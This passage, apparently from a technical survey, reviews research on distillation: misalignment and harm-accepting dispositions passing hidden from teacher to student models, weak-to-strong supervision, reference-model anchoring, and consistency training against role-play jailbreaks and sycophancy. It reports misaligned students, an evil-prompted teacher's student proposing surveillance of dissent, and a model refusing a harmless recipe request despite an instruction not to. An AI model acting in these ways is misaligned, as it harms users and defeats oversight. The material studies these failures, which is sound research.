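| Sports summaries | Medical tutoring | 5.0 | 19.5 | 20.8 | 5.8 |
| Sports summaries | Sports summaries | 8.5 | 24.5 | 22.2 | 10.5 |

Changing the teacher moved the medical tutoring rate by more than 50 points, while changing the writer moved no figure by more than five. Askin and colleagues conclude that the teacher determines where misalignment appears and the data control how much gets through. A teacher's pattern of misalignment isn't always the obvious one, however. The teacher corrupted on medical tutoring produced more bad sports summaries than the teacher corrupted on sports summaries did.

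Across the grid, a student's misalignment matched the teacher's task more closely than its topic. A student whose teacher gave bad medical tutoring was more likely to give bad finance tutoring than to write bad medical summaries. A developer choosing tests for a student should therefore vary the task as well as the subject, and should start from what the teacher does badly rather than from the content of the training set, which is a poor guide.

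The same mechanism can also help developers. Askin and colleagues trained misaligned students to match the original aligned model. Misaligned answers from Llama students fell from 75.3% to 0.4% when the training text came from the harmless prompts. They fell to 3.3% even when the text was the answers that had made the students misaligned, because the aligned teacher gave those answers low probability. (The paper prints identical figures for Llama on harmless prompts and for Qwen on unsafe text, so one of those rows may be a copying error.) All three training methods brought students close to the original model's level, whereas misaligned teachers passed on only part of their misalignment.

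Askin and colleagues suggest that repair was easier because the models had been through extensive safety training and the damage was recent and narrow. The teacher was also an earlier version of the student, which makes this close to the most favorable case for a developer.

### Imprinting across different models

Transfer doesn't always require shared weights. *Imprinting* shows that when the training data are ordinary prose, a developer can't rely on preventing it by taking the teacher from another model family.

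Its opposed teachers both started as Qwen3-32B. The researchers wrote prompts for 22 first-person scenarios, each ending in a choice between a practical goal and avoiding harm, and trained one teacher toward each choice. During this training they pushed the model's activations toward the opposite choice, so that the disposition would hold under pressure. They measured the result on ManagerBench, a test in which an AI managing an operation can meet its goal by accepting a stated risk to people. The original model avoided the harm in 50.6% of scenarios, the harm-avoiding teacher in 56.3% and the harm-accepting teacher in 24.9%. The teachers' general ability and their responses to plainly harmful requests didn't change significantly.

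The teachers then answered science and other technical questions from a pool of 16,364. The researchers kept only questions that every version of the teacher had answered correctly at least once, and trained the students on correct answers. The students were Qwen2.5-7B, Ministral-8B and Granite-4.1-8B. None shared the teacher's base model, and two came from other companies' model families. The students got better at science, but they also took on their teacher's disposition. Qwen avoided harm in 58.7% of scenarios when trained on the harm-avoiding teacher's answers and in 31.0% when trained on the harm-accepting teacher's, a gap of 27.7 points. For Granite the gap was 23.5 points. The teachers were 31.4 points apart, so most of their difference passed to these two students through answers to science questions.

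In one scenario, faster routes would halve a fleet's delivery times but carry a 5% chance of minor injuries to pedestrians. Both Granite students listed much the same advantages and risks, but one chose the faster routes, partly because other companies had accepted similar risks, and the other kept the safe ones. The drawback was that students of the harm-avoiding teacher also became less willing to pursue a goal when only property was at stake, so they hadn't simply become better at recognizing danger to people.

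The steering account may explain why this crosses between model families when a love of owls didn't, although nobody has tested that explanation here. Some of a vector's effects depend on its meaning, and others are peculiar to one model. Filtering text down to bare numbers removes the first kind, but in several paragraphs of reasoning some of it may survive in word choices too subtle for a reader or classifier to notice, and other models could learn from those.

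The study has two important limits. First, transfer was weaker when the teachers were versions of Mistral-Small-3.2-24B. Ministral students still ranked in the expected order, with smaller differences, but Granite students hardly differed. The two Mistral teachers were 26.8 points apart, nearly as far as the Qwen ones, so a weak contrast between teachers isn't an obvious explanation, and the researchers didn't find the cause. Second, the students showed no consistent pattern on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which measure how often a model complies with harmful requests, but the teachers hadn't differed significantly on those benchmarks either. The result shows that one disposition can change without the other, but leaves open whether a teacher's refusal habits would transfer in the same way.

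The on-policy version gave smaller gaps. After training on 6,943 questions, the students of the opposed teachers ended up 7.4 points apart for Qwen and 9.1 for Granite. In Askin and colleagues' experiments, on-policy training had passed on more than training on written answers did. The two studies differ in too many ways to say why their results differ, but scoring across model families is harder because the models split text into different tokens.

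### Attempts to remove the imprint

The researchers then left divergence tokens out of the training loss. To find them, they gave both teachers the same preceding text at each position and checked whether the teachers' top choices differed, which happened at about 2% of positions. Many were everyday words such as "how," "rather" and "hold," which were divergence tokens only in certain places. As a control, the researchers excluded an equal number of other positions at random. The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which each student avoided harm.

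| Student | Positions excluded | Harm-avoiding teacher | Harm-accepting teacher | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 58.7 | 31.0 | 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Random | 58.1 | 31.0 | 27.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Divergence tokens | 51.3 | 31.7 | 19.6 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | None | 51.5 | 28.1 | 23.5 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Random | 53.6 | 27.5 | 26.1 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Divergence tokens | 46.3 | 36.8 | 9.5 |

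So a tiny share of the text accounted for a large share of the effect, and dropping it did not significantly reduce accuracy on science questions. But the gap can narrow without making the student of a bad teacher much safer. For Qwen, nearly all of the narrowing came from the student of the harm-avoiding teacher. The student of the harm-accepting teacher barely improved, and that is the result that matters to a developer worried about a bad teacher. The method also requires a second teacher with the opposite disposition for comparison, which a developer who doesn't suspect a trait won't have.

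Paraphrasing the teachers' answers, which seems a more natural precaution, did not remove the difference between their students. The researchers had each of the three untrained student models paraphrase the answers, then trained new students on the results. In all nine combinations of rewriter and student, the student of the harm-avoiding teacher still avoided more harm than its counterpart. When Qwen2.5-7B did the rewriting, over 60% of the words taken from the original divergence positions were still divergence tokens.

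Rewriting also introduced the rewriter's own influence. After training on the unmodified teacher's answers as paraphrased by Ministral, the Qwen student avoided harm 14.5 points less often than before any training. When Granite paraphrased the answers, the student avoided harm 18.6 points more often than before training. The choice of paraphraser mattered more here than the choice between the two opposed teachers had. A developer who uses another model to clean up a teacher's text has in effect added a second reference model, probably without testing it for this purpose.

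Last, the researchers tried safety training after distillation. They applied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favor the better of two answers, to students of the harm-accepting teacher and students of the original Qwen3-32B. With general safety data, DPO raised harm avoidance in all of them. For Granite, it rose from 28.1% to 65.5% in the harm-accepting teacher's student and from 44.7% to 72.5% in the original model's student, which cut the gap from 16.6 points to 7.0. For Qwen2.5-7B, the gap fell only from 14.6 points to 12.8. Preference pairs written specifically about trading safety against goals did no better at closing the gap. Supervised fine-tuning on safety data lowered harm avoidance to below 8% in every student and made them all much more willing to comply with harmful requests.

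After general DPO, the Qwen student of the harm-accepting teacher complied with 4% of HarmBench's harmful requests, compared with 7% for the student of the original teacher. A developer choosing between them on that benchmark would have picked the student of the harm-accepting teacher, even though it more readily puts people at risk.

### More data make the trait clearer

Developers usually expect a larger training set to average out a teacher's quirks. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, found that it can average out the noise and leave the quirk. They gave teachers a favorite animal or plant, had them produce restricted data such as number-only completions, and trained students on different amounts of it. For each possible favorite they measured how far the student's preference rose above that of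 a matched student whose teacher had no such trait. They then computed a margin:

margin = rise for the teacher's favorite − largest rise for any other candidate

The margin was positive for only 2 of 16 animals with 1,000 examples, but for 14 with 40,000. For plants, it was positive for 2 of 16 with 10,000 examples and 11 with 100,000. Students trained on small datasets often learned a preference close to the target. For example, a teacher's preference for tigers became a preference for lions in the student, and a preference for dolphins became one for whales. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes a similar progression over the course of training, in which similar traits rise together at first and separate later.

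In the simplest picture, every example carries the same faint bias plus independent noise. The ratio of bias to noise then grows with the square root of the number of examples, so 40 times as many examples make the bias about 6.3 times clearer. Repeating old examples wouldn't help in the same way, and experiments by Dong and colleagues support this. With the training set fixed at 60,000 rows, the trait grew clearer as the number of distinct rows increased.

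The same thing happened with a teacher whose system prompt told it to be evil. Judge models rated 2.0% of a control student's answers unsafe. For students of the evil teacher, the rate was 10.7% with 10,000 examples, 23.0% with 20,000 and 33.7% with 40,000, and human raters gave slightly higher figures. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the student trained on 40,000 examples proposed surveillance and control of dissent. Yet the students were still about as likely to begin their answers to plainly harmful requests with a refusal such as "Sorry". A pilot run on a quarter of the data would have shown less than a third of the final unsafe rate, and a refusal test might not have detected the change at either size.

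Dong and colleagues also found some transfer between model families. For animals and plants it was weaker and noisier, but it still grew with the amount of data. In one test, they used a prompt to tell a Qwen teacher that it was a different company's model, then removed every model name from its output. When they told the teacher it was GPT, a Gemma student trained on 100,000 examples ranked GPT as its own most likely identity. Some earlier failures to find transfer between families may therefore be due to small datasets as much as to a real barrier.

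In all of these studies, researchers installed the trait on purpose and knew what to look for. Two commercial models chosen as teachers would differ in many smaller ways at once. Dong and colleagues found that even two traits compete. When a teacher's prompt named a favorite animal and a favorite plant, the one mentioned first came through more strongly, and the other emerged only with more data. Researchers don't yet know how much of an ordinary teacher's character passes to its students along with its answers, or which parts would be strong enough to notice.

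## When the reference model is weaker than the student

A developer may have a small model whose safety behavior people have checked carefully and a much larger model that needs the same behavior. In weak-to-strong training, the small model, called the weak supervisor, labels the training data, and the large model learns from those labels.

A student may do better than its supervisor, instead of copying its mistakes, because of what it learned before fine-tuning. A large model can probably already tell a threat from a request for safety advice. Labels that are right most of the time may then be enough to show it which distinction the developer cares about, and it can apply that distinction correctly even where the labels are wrong.

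### The original experiments

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023), from OpenAI, introduced the method to study the future problem of people supervising models more capable than themselves. A small model took the place of the people. For each task, the researchers fine-tuned the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a larger model on those labels. They also separately fine-tuned the larger model on correct labels to see how well it could do. All the models were from the GPT-4 family, and the largest had used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest.

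Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The ceiling is the accuracy of the large model trained on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered 15 of the 20 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, so its performance gap recovered (PGR) is 75%. PGR is zero if the student only matches its supervisor and negative if it does worse.

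PGR reflects only the net change in errors. In this example, the supervisor gets 40 of 100 prompts wrong and the student gets 25 wrong. The student may have corrected 15 of the supervisor's errors and added none, or corrected 30 and made 15 new ones on prompts the supervisor got right. In a safety update, the new errors could matter more than the corrected ones.

The results depended heavily on the task. On 22 language classification tasks, on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students could recover more than 40% of the gap when the two models were close in size, but almost none with the smallest supervisors. On reward modeling, in which a model predicts which of several ChatGPT answers people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. In the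 example above, recovering 10% would put the student at 62% when it could have reached 80%. Reward modeling is the closest of the three to a safety update, because its labels record judgments about how an assistant should behave. Burns and colleagues did not establish why students did so much worse on it.

Training through a chain of intermediate-sized models helped on chess but not on reward modeling. A larger improvement came from the confidence loss, which mixes the student's own opinion into each label:

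target = (1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's answer, rounded to 0 or 1

Suppose the supervisor gives a request a 30% chance of being harmless, the student's prediction leans toward harmless, and α is 0.5. The target is then 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1, or 65%, so the student learns to classify the request as harmless even though the supervisor rated it as probably harmful. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, training on such targets raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, but it slightly hurt smaller students. The formula also reinforces the student's wrong predictions, so it works only if the student is usually right where the two models' predictions differ.

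### How much of the supervisor's error the students copied

Burns and colleagues also measured how often students agreed with their supervisors. If a supervisor is right on 60 of 100 prompts and its student agrees with it on 75, the two must share at least 15 errors. Without the confidence loss, students' agreement rates were often noticeably higher than their supervisors' accuracy, so these students had copied some mistakes. Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, despite having more capacity to copy. The confidence loss reduced agreement mainly on examples the supervisor had mislabeled.

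The student copied the supervisor more as training went on. When the supervisor was much smaller than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. Stopping when accuracy peaked would have raised PGR by about 5 points on reward modeling and 15 on the language tasks, but finding that peak requires correct labels. On the language tasks, stopping when the student best matched held-out supervisor labels gained only about a third as much.

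Yao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence*, proved a related limit for a broad family of loss functions. The difference between the student's error and the supervisor's is at most a constant times the square root of the disagreement between the two models. If the student has unlimited data and fits the labels perfectly, the disagreement goes to zero, and so does any improvement over the supervisor. Because training minimizes this disagreement, a developer who wants the student to outperform the supervisor has to stop short of fully minimizing it or change the objective.

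### Random errors and systematic ones

A student can average away its supervisor's random errors. Suppose a supervisor labels 30% of harmless chemistry questions as harmful, and nothing in the questions predicts which ones it will mislabel. The student's best prediction is then that each question has a 70% chance of being labeled harmless. If it picks the more likely label, it will be right on all of them, even though its supervisor was right on only 70%.

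Now suppose the supervisor makes the same number of errors, but only on questions that mention acid. The student can learn the rule "harmful if it mentions acid" and repeat every error, which leaves it no more accurate than the supervisor.

Burns and colleagues tested this with science questions. They trained simple classifiers on a model's internal features, giving the student every feature the supervisor used plus some others, so that it could reproduce the supervisor's predictions exactly. The student barely improved on its supervisor. When the labels instead had the same number of errors placed at random, the student became substantially more accurate than its labels. When the researchers added random errors to the supervisor's labels, the student was roughly as accurate as the supervisor's original labels.

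They also made imitation trivial by adding the supervisor's opinion to the end of every prompt. The average PGR fell from about 20% to 0.2% with ordinary training, and from about 80% to 4.6% with the confidence loss. The students were large pretrained models that could have answered many of the questions correctly, but copying the opinion fitted the labels better.

Whether the reference model's random errors average out also depends on how the student produces its output. A classifier can remove them by picking the likelier label, but a language model usually samples its answers, so it can reproduce them. If it has learned a 30% chance of refusing harmless chemistry questions, it will refuse about 30% of them.

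In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) found evidence that opposite errors in written text don't simply cancel. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on political articles from four viewpoints, two progressive and two conservative. The model's score for even-handedness fell from 82.0% to about 50%. When each training prompt correctly named the viewpoint and the test prompt asked for an unbiased article, the score was 64.8%, still well below the original model's. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the articles, so the experiment tested slanted data rather than a weak supervisor. A related Claude model graded the results, which may have affected the scores.

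### When disagreement is a good sign

Theorists call the average difference between the student's and supervisor's predictions the misfit. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, give the general form of a bound that uses it:

student error ≤ supervisor error − (misfit − ε)

Both errors are average losses measured against the correct answers. In the ideal case, the bound guarantees that the student's error is lower than the supervisor's by at least the misfit. The residual ε allows for how far the student is from that case. If the supervisor's error is 0.20, the misfit is 0.08 and ε is 0.02, the student's error is at most 0.20 − 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.14.

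The earliest version of the bound, by Charikar and colleagues, shows geometrically why disagreeing with the training labels can reduce error. Each possible model is a point, and the squared distance between two points is the error of one model measured against the other. The student can reach only the points in a certain region, and training takes it to the one nearest its supervisor. The argument assumes that this region includes the correct model and is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The lines from the student to the supervisor and to the correct model then meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras's theorem, the student's squared distance from the correct model is smaller than the supervisor's by at least the misfit, which is the squared distance between the student and the supervisor.

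These are strong assumptions, and neural-network classifiers generally break the one about convexity. Xu and colleagues remove it, along with the assumption that the student can represent the correct answers, by averaging over the randomness of training. For squared loss they get

ε = 2 × √(student error) × √(squared distance from student to average supervisor)

where the average supervisor is the mean of all the supervisors that might have produced this student. If the student matches that mean, ε is zero and the improvement equals the variation among those supervisors. So what the student is guaranteed to remove is the random part of its supervisor's error, and any error that all the possible supervisors share stays in.

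The formula explains how a student can improve, but a developer can't easily use it to certify a student. It includes the student's own error and the average supervisor, which nobody can generally compute. As a rough substitute for that average, Xu and colleagues combined the labels of several supervisors trained on different data. On a set of product reviews, this lowered the students' loss, mostly by reducing variance. But the larger part of the loss was bias, the error that remains after averaging, and bigger students had less of it.

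Without some knowledge of ε, we can infer little about the student's error from the misfit. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (Osooli, Batool and colleagues, 2026) derives an upper limit on that error under squared loss without any assumption about ε: (√supervisor error + √misfit)². With the same figures as before, the upper limit is 0.53 and the matching lower limit is 0.03. This is the squared-loss counterpart of the earlier disagreement bound, and here more misfit raises the worst-case error.

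*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) gives an example in which the same disagreement helps in one case and hurts in another. Let u, z and v be independent features of a prompt, each equal to 1 or −1 with equal probability. A supervisor gives each prompt the score 2u + z + v. The student can't represent v, so it learns 2u + z. The two scores differ by v on every prompt, so the misfit is 1.

If the correct score is ½u + v, the supervisor was right about v, and dropping v raises the squared error from 3.25 to 4.25. If the correct score is −½u − v, the supervisor had the wrong sign on v, and dropping it lowers the error from 11.25 to 8.25. The prompts and the two models' scores are identical in both cases, so a developer can't tell them apart with any amount of unlabeled data.

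The example also illustrates why a supervisor's accuracy is a poor guide to its value, since a student inherits only the errors it can represent. In another of Li and Cai's examples, two supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, but one leads to a student error of 3 and the other to a student error of 6. Li and Cai show that correct labels can settle which supervisor is more useful, and that the number of labels required depends on how much the unlabeled data leave unresolved, not on the size of the student's representation. Their theory covers students whose predictions depend linearly on their training labels, which excludes ordinary fine-tuning of a whole language model.

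### What pretraining adds

If weak labels work by pointing to something the student already knows, they should fail on a student that hasn't learned it yet. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this on 154 pretraining checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B. At each checkpoint, they trained a classifier on the model's features using labels from a model with about a billion parameters. The classifiers predicted which answers people found more helpful and which were more harmless.

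Students from the earliest stages of pretraining did worse than their supervisors. Students from later stages overtook their supervisors, then stopped improving and fluctuated. On harmlessness, the Pythia students did best at the stages where a linear classifier could already detect the relevant distinction in the model's features (an R² of about 0.90). This supports the idea that weak labels draw out existing knowledge, but it is a correlation across stages of the same model, and many things improve together during pretraining.

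The same researchers' theory, which uses a much simpler model of pretraining, also contains an error term that more labels don't remove. The upper bound on the student's final squared distance from the correct solution includes 2φ²/μ², where φ bounds the supervisor's systematic bias and μ measures how strongly training pulls the student toward the correct solution. Doubling φ quadruples this term. In their simulations, well-pretrained students quickly overtook the supervisor, then slowly fell back toward its level as training continued.

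Other theories don't rely on pretraining. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three explanations from earlier work: the student can represent more than its supervisor, its training penalizes complicated solutions more heavily, or its training stops early. The paper also describes two regimes of its own. In one, the student outperforms its supervisor only if the number of weak labels falls within a certain range. In the other, a wide enough student benefits from more labels. A developer therefore can't assume that collecting more labels from a weak reference is harmless.

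### Using the weak labels selectively

A developer can also use the supervisor's labels only for questions the student can't answer by itself. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) trains a classifier to predict whether the student knows the answer to a question. If the predicted probability is above 80%, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise it trains on the supervisor's label, adjusted toward the labels of similar questions. The table shows accuracy in percent with GPT-2 as the supervisor and Qwen-14B as the student.

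| Task | Supervisor | Ordinary training | Confidence loss | Selective labels | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (SciQ) | 64.70 | 77.90 | 82.20 | 83.30 | 93.40 |
| Yes-or-no reading questions (BoolQ) | 64.91 | 65.89 | 62.22 | 68.64 | 89.91 |
| Commonsense reading (CosmosQA) | 67.17 | 71.99 | 73.37 | 75.11 | 89.72 |

The selective method did best on all three tasks, but on BoolQ it still recovered only 15% of the performance gap. The confidence loss made the BoolQ student worse than its supervisor, with a PGR of −11%, so relying on the student's own answers can hurt performance. The selective method partly avoids this by using a classifier to check whether the student's answer is likely to be right. The classifier must be trained on questions with known answers, although these can come from other datasets. Such questions are easy to find for science but harder to find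 for borderline requests, where the classifier would reflect the judgments of whoever labeled them.

*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) proposes dropping the labels. The strong model writes several answers, and the weak model comments on each. A frozen copy of the strong model is given the comments and serves as the teacher for the student, which doesn't see them. The weak model only has to give useful comments that don't mislead, which may be easier than choosing the right answer. It could still mislead the student on subjects where it doesn't recognize problems.

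### What the supervisor meant or what it would say

In a safety update, a student could learn to predict whether a request is harmful or whether the supervisor would call it harmful. Researchers who study how to get models to report what they know call the first a direct translator and the second a human simulator, because the supervisor they have in mind is usually human. Both give the same answers when the supervisor is right, but only the simulator matches the supervisor's labels when the supervisor is wrong, so training on those labels favors the simulator.

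When a supervisor's errors follow a simple rule, more data from that supervisor increase the pressure on the student to learn the rule. For a rough estimate, suppose the supervisor mislabels 50 of 1,000 training prompts this way, and a student gives 99% probability to whichever label it expects. A student that predicts actual harm incurs about 4.6 nats more loss on each mislabeled prompt than one that has learned the rule, or about 230 nats in total. With only two such prompts, the difference is about 9 nats, which the student's existing sense of what is harmful might easily outweigh. Random errors don't create this pressure, because there is no simple rule to learn.

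Burns and colleagues warn that their results may be too optimistic. Their students hadn't learned how small models go wrong, but future models will have read a huge amount of human writing and may find human mistakes easy to predict. The students had also probably seen many of the correct answers in pretraining, at least indirectly. To test whether this mattered, the researchers used an image model that had never seen category labels. Its supervisor was 56.6% accurate, the student reached 64.2% and the ceiling was 74.9%, so the student recovered 41.5% of the gap between supervisor and ceiling. The students' improvement therefore doesn't depend entirely on having seen the answers before.

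But a student that knows the right answer may not give it. In a second experiment, Harris and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to check users' answers to one-digit addition problems, and rewarded it partly for agreeing with the user. After training, it still accepted wrong answers 47.9% of the time, about the same as before. The average rate fell to 21.6% when each prompt described how easily the evaluator could be swayed and the test prompt described a strict evaluator, but only six of the nine training runs improved much. The model can surely add one-digit numbers, so the remaining errors came from what it had learned to say.

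Osooli and colleagues looked for a different problem, where the student becomes confidently wrong about cases its supervisor was unsure of. They trained weak Llama models on human preferences about helpful and harmless answers, had them relabel other pairs of answers, and trained stronger models on the new labels. They then measured the share of the strong model's errors in which it clearly preferred the worse answer while the weak model was close to undecided. They call this blind-spot deception, although the metric measures confidence rather than intent to deceive.

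On one dataset, the share was 45.7% when both models had been trained with reinforcement learning, and at most 1.9% for the other three combinations of training methods. On the second dataset, the highest share was 16.2%, when the weak model had only supervised fine-tuning and the strong one had reinforcement learning. Strong models whose confidence varied more tended to have higher shares, but this rank correlation of 0.93 is based on only eight combinations of dataset and training methods. The measure covers only the strong model's errors, so a high share doesn't necessarily mean many errors overall.

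These students can't have copied a confident mistake, because their supervisors weren't confident on those examples. The labels may still have contributed because, like single sampled answers, they don't record how strong each preference was. A student trained on many weak preferences that are wrong in the same way could learn a firm rule from them.

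## When the reference is an earlier version of the same model

Most preference training already has a reference model, usually the student's own previous version, because the anchoring penalty needs one. A reward model is reliable only on text like its training data, so a student trained without the penalty can drift into strange answers that score well by mistake. Developers use the previous version to make this drift less likely, and rarely because its behavior is right.

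### What the anchor does to the odds

Let π be the student, π_ref the reference and r(y) the reward for an answer y. For each prompt, training maximizes

average of r(y) over the student's answers − β × D(π‖π_ref),

where β is the strength of the anchor, written λ earlier. The best possible student is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. In terms of π*, the objective equals β log Z − β × D(π‖π*). The first term doesn't depend on the student, so the student does best when its divergence from π* is zero. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this optimum as the reference policy "tilted by exponentiated reward."

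With two possible answers, the tilt multiplies the odds of the better one by exp(advantage/β), where the advantage is the difference in reward. Suppose the reference answers a harmful request unsafely 20% of the time, the safe answer's reward is 1 higher than the unsafe one's, and β is 1. The weights are 0.8 × e ≈ 2.17 for the safe answer and 0.2 for the unsafe one, so the ideal student still answers unsafely 8.4% of the time. These unsafe answers come from the reference, not from a fault in the reward or the training. Getting them below 1% would take an advantage of about 3.2.

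The anchor holds back good behavior in the same way. Suppose the reference gives the right answer to a hard question 0.1% of the time, the advantage is again 1, and β is 0.5. The odds rise by a factor of e² ≈ 7.4, so the right answer reaches only 0.73%. Weakening the anchor to β = 0.1 would raise it to about 96%. But it would do the same for an equally rare wrong answer if the reward mistakenly gave it the same advantage, so a developer should loosen the anchor only as far as they trust the reward.

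DPO does without a separate reward model, but the reference is still in its loss:

−log σ(β × (m − m_ref)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here m is the log probability the student gives to the preferred answer minus the log probability it gives to the rejected answer, and m_ref is the same difference for the reference. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the training signal fades once m exceeds m_ref, even if the student still favors the rejected answer. In the paper's example, β is 1, the reference favors the rejected answer by 3 nats and the student favors it by 1. The pair then gets a weight of 0.12, compared with 0.73 if the reference were neutral. On a standard preference dataset, even a reference that had already been through preference training favored the rejected answer in about 45% of pairs. Some of these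 rankings may reflect length, since longer answers tend to have lower total probabilities. Treating the reference as neutral on such pairs gave an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO on tests of general instruction following.

This fading resembles the effect of the anchored objective, since π* also keeps whatever part of the reference's preference the reward doesn't outweigh. But *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) shows that DPO's optimum can differ from π*, so the match isn't exact.

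The anchor also gives less protection than it seems to when the reference only imitates people the developer trusts. Suppose those people would never take some action, but the reference's training data contains nothing like the present situation, and it gives the action a probability of 0.1%. A student that always takes the action incurs a penalty of log 1000, about 6.9 nats, however harmful the action is. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this for an idealized imitator that considers every computable pattern. In an unprecedented situation, a policy with nearly the highest possible reward can stay close to the imitator in KL divergence, and more data from trusted people barely helps. In the paper's experiment, fine-tuning a language model against a Mixtral-8x7B anchor led to a bad but not catastrophic outcome. The paper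 proposes an anchor that asks for help when it is uncertain, but nobody can yet build one at scale.

### Should alignment come before distillation?

Developers often distill a large model into a small one, then run preference training on the small model with a copy of itself as the reference. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (Cha and Cho, 2025) argues that they should instead align the large model first and then distill it. Distillation tends to drop a model's rarer behaviors. These are then hard to recover through preference training, because the small model seldom produces them and receives a large penalty when it does.

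The paper's clearest evidence comes from an artificial task in which each behavior is a cluster of points on a plane. The true distribution had eight clusters, the larger model could represent six, and the distilled model three or four. The reward favored points near one chosen cluster. Over 20 runs per setting, aligning before distilling generally led to higher rewards and less variation between runs than distilling first, and longer training didn't make up the difference.

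The formula for π* supports the argument, but the size of the effect depends heavily on β. With an advantage of 1 and β = 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of about 22,000, enough to bring an answer with a probability of 1 in 22,000 up to roughly even odds. But the student would have to write about 22,000 answers, on average, to produce that answer once. A poor reference can therefore block learning even when the penalty is small enough to allow the change.

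Cha and Cho's argument about DPO is less convincing. They argue that the training signal nearly vanishes when the reference gives the preferred answer a tiny probability. But the student normally starts as a copy of the reference, so m equals m_ref and every pair begins with a weight of 0.5. The signal fades only after the student has improved on the reference.

Their language-model experiment also favors their conclusion. The better reference was a SmolLM2 model with 360 million parameters, and the poorer one was a 135-million-parameter model distilled from it. All the text began with the prompt "The." The reward measured how likely a text was under a third model, distilled from the 360-million-parameter one at a low sampling temperature, which favors that model's most common output. So the reward favored what the better reference already wrote often, whereas the theory is about desirable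 behavior that is rare. Aligning first earned more reward with both training algorithms, averaged over three runs, but the references differed in size as well as coverage, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

For a safety update, the order of alignment and distillation probably matters less for plain refusals, which most references already produce often, than for rare warnings. Aligning first also leaves distillation as the last step, and models distilled from SafeLM became less safe than their teacher after later fine-tuning. A developer who follows Cha and Cho's advice still has to test the small model and may have to align it again.

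### Using the answer to a plain request

In the cases so far, the earlier version limits how much training changes the model. It can also supply the training target if it behaves well under easier conditions. For example, a model may refuse a direct request for help building a bomb but comply when the user asks for realistic fiction about building one. Its refusal of the direct request can then be the training target for the disguised one.

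Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrapped harmful requests in jailbreaks such as role-play (*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, 2025). They kept the pairs in which the model refused the plain request but complied with the wrapped one, which left 830 to 1,330 examples per model. They then fine-tuned each model to answer the wrapped request with the refusal it had given to the plain one. A second method trained the model's activations on the wrapped prompt to match those on the plain prompt, over the text shared at the end of both prompts. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, in percent.

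| Training target | Attack success, ClearHarm | Attack success, WildguardTest | Harmless requests answered, XSTest | Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 67.8 | 47.2 | 89.5 | 98.1 |
| Own answers to plain requests | 2.9 | 8.4 | 77.9 | 73.1 |
| Own activations on plain requests | 52.2 | 24.0 | 81.4 | 95.2 |
| Own plain answer over own wrapped answer (DPO) | 3.5 | 8.1 | 83.7 | 63.8 |
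| Answers from Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11.2 | 13.9 | 82.6 | 87.5 |

Training on the model's own answers stopped most attacks but also made the model refuse more harmless requests. The two harmless sets contain only 191 prompts, all chosen because they look dangerous, so ordinary users would see fewer refusals than these sets suggest. The training data had no harmless examples, and Irpan and colleagues expect adding some would help.

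They argue that fresh answers from the current model are better targets than stored ones, which may follow an outdated policy or come from a weaker model. Their evidence is mixed. In training against sycophancy, where a model goes along with a user's mistaken view, using old answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on a broad knowledge test from 90.3% to 66.4%, while using the model's own answers left the score at 89.1%. But in training against jailbreaks, using answers from the older Gemma 2 lowered the attack success rate on ClearHarm for Gemma 3 4B from 88.8% to 3.9%, while using the model's own answers lowered it only to 33.7%. Fresh answers reflect a new policy only after the developer has taught the model to follow it on plain requests.

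*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto et al., 2026) used on-policy distillation. The student received the altered prompt, and a frozen copy of the same model, acting as teacher, received the clean one. Averaged over three models, the student chose the user's wrong answer on 8.1% of questions, down from 15.4% before training, compared with 11.2% after training on fixed answers. Training on fixed answers also lowered gpt-oss-20b's scores on three general benchmarks by 15 to 35 points, while the on-policy version stayed within about 7 points of the original.

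The same method can teach a model to use a safety fact without a reminder. In one example, the copy's prompt included the fact that children under two shouldn't eat uncut cherry tomatoes, and instructions to answer helpfully, include the warning and not refuse. When asked for a toddler's snack recipe without that prompt, the trained student correctly explained the choking risk, but it began by declining to recommend such a recipe, contrary to the instruction not to refuse.

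### Repeated self-distillation

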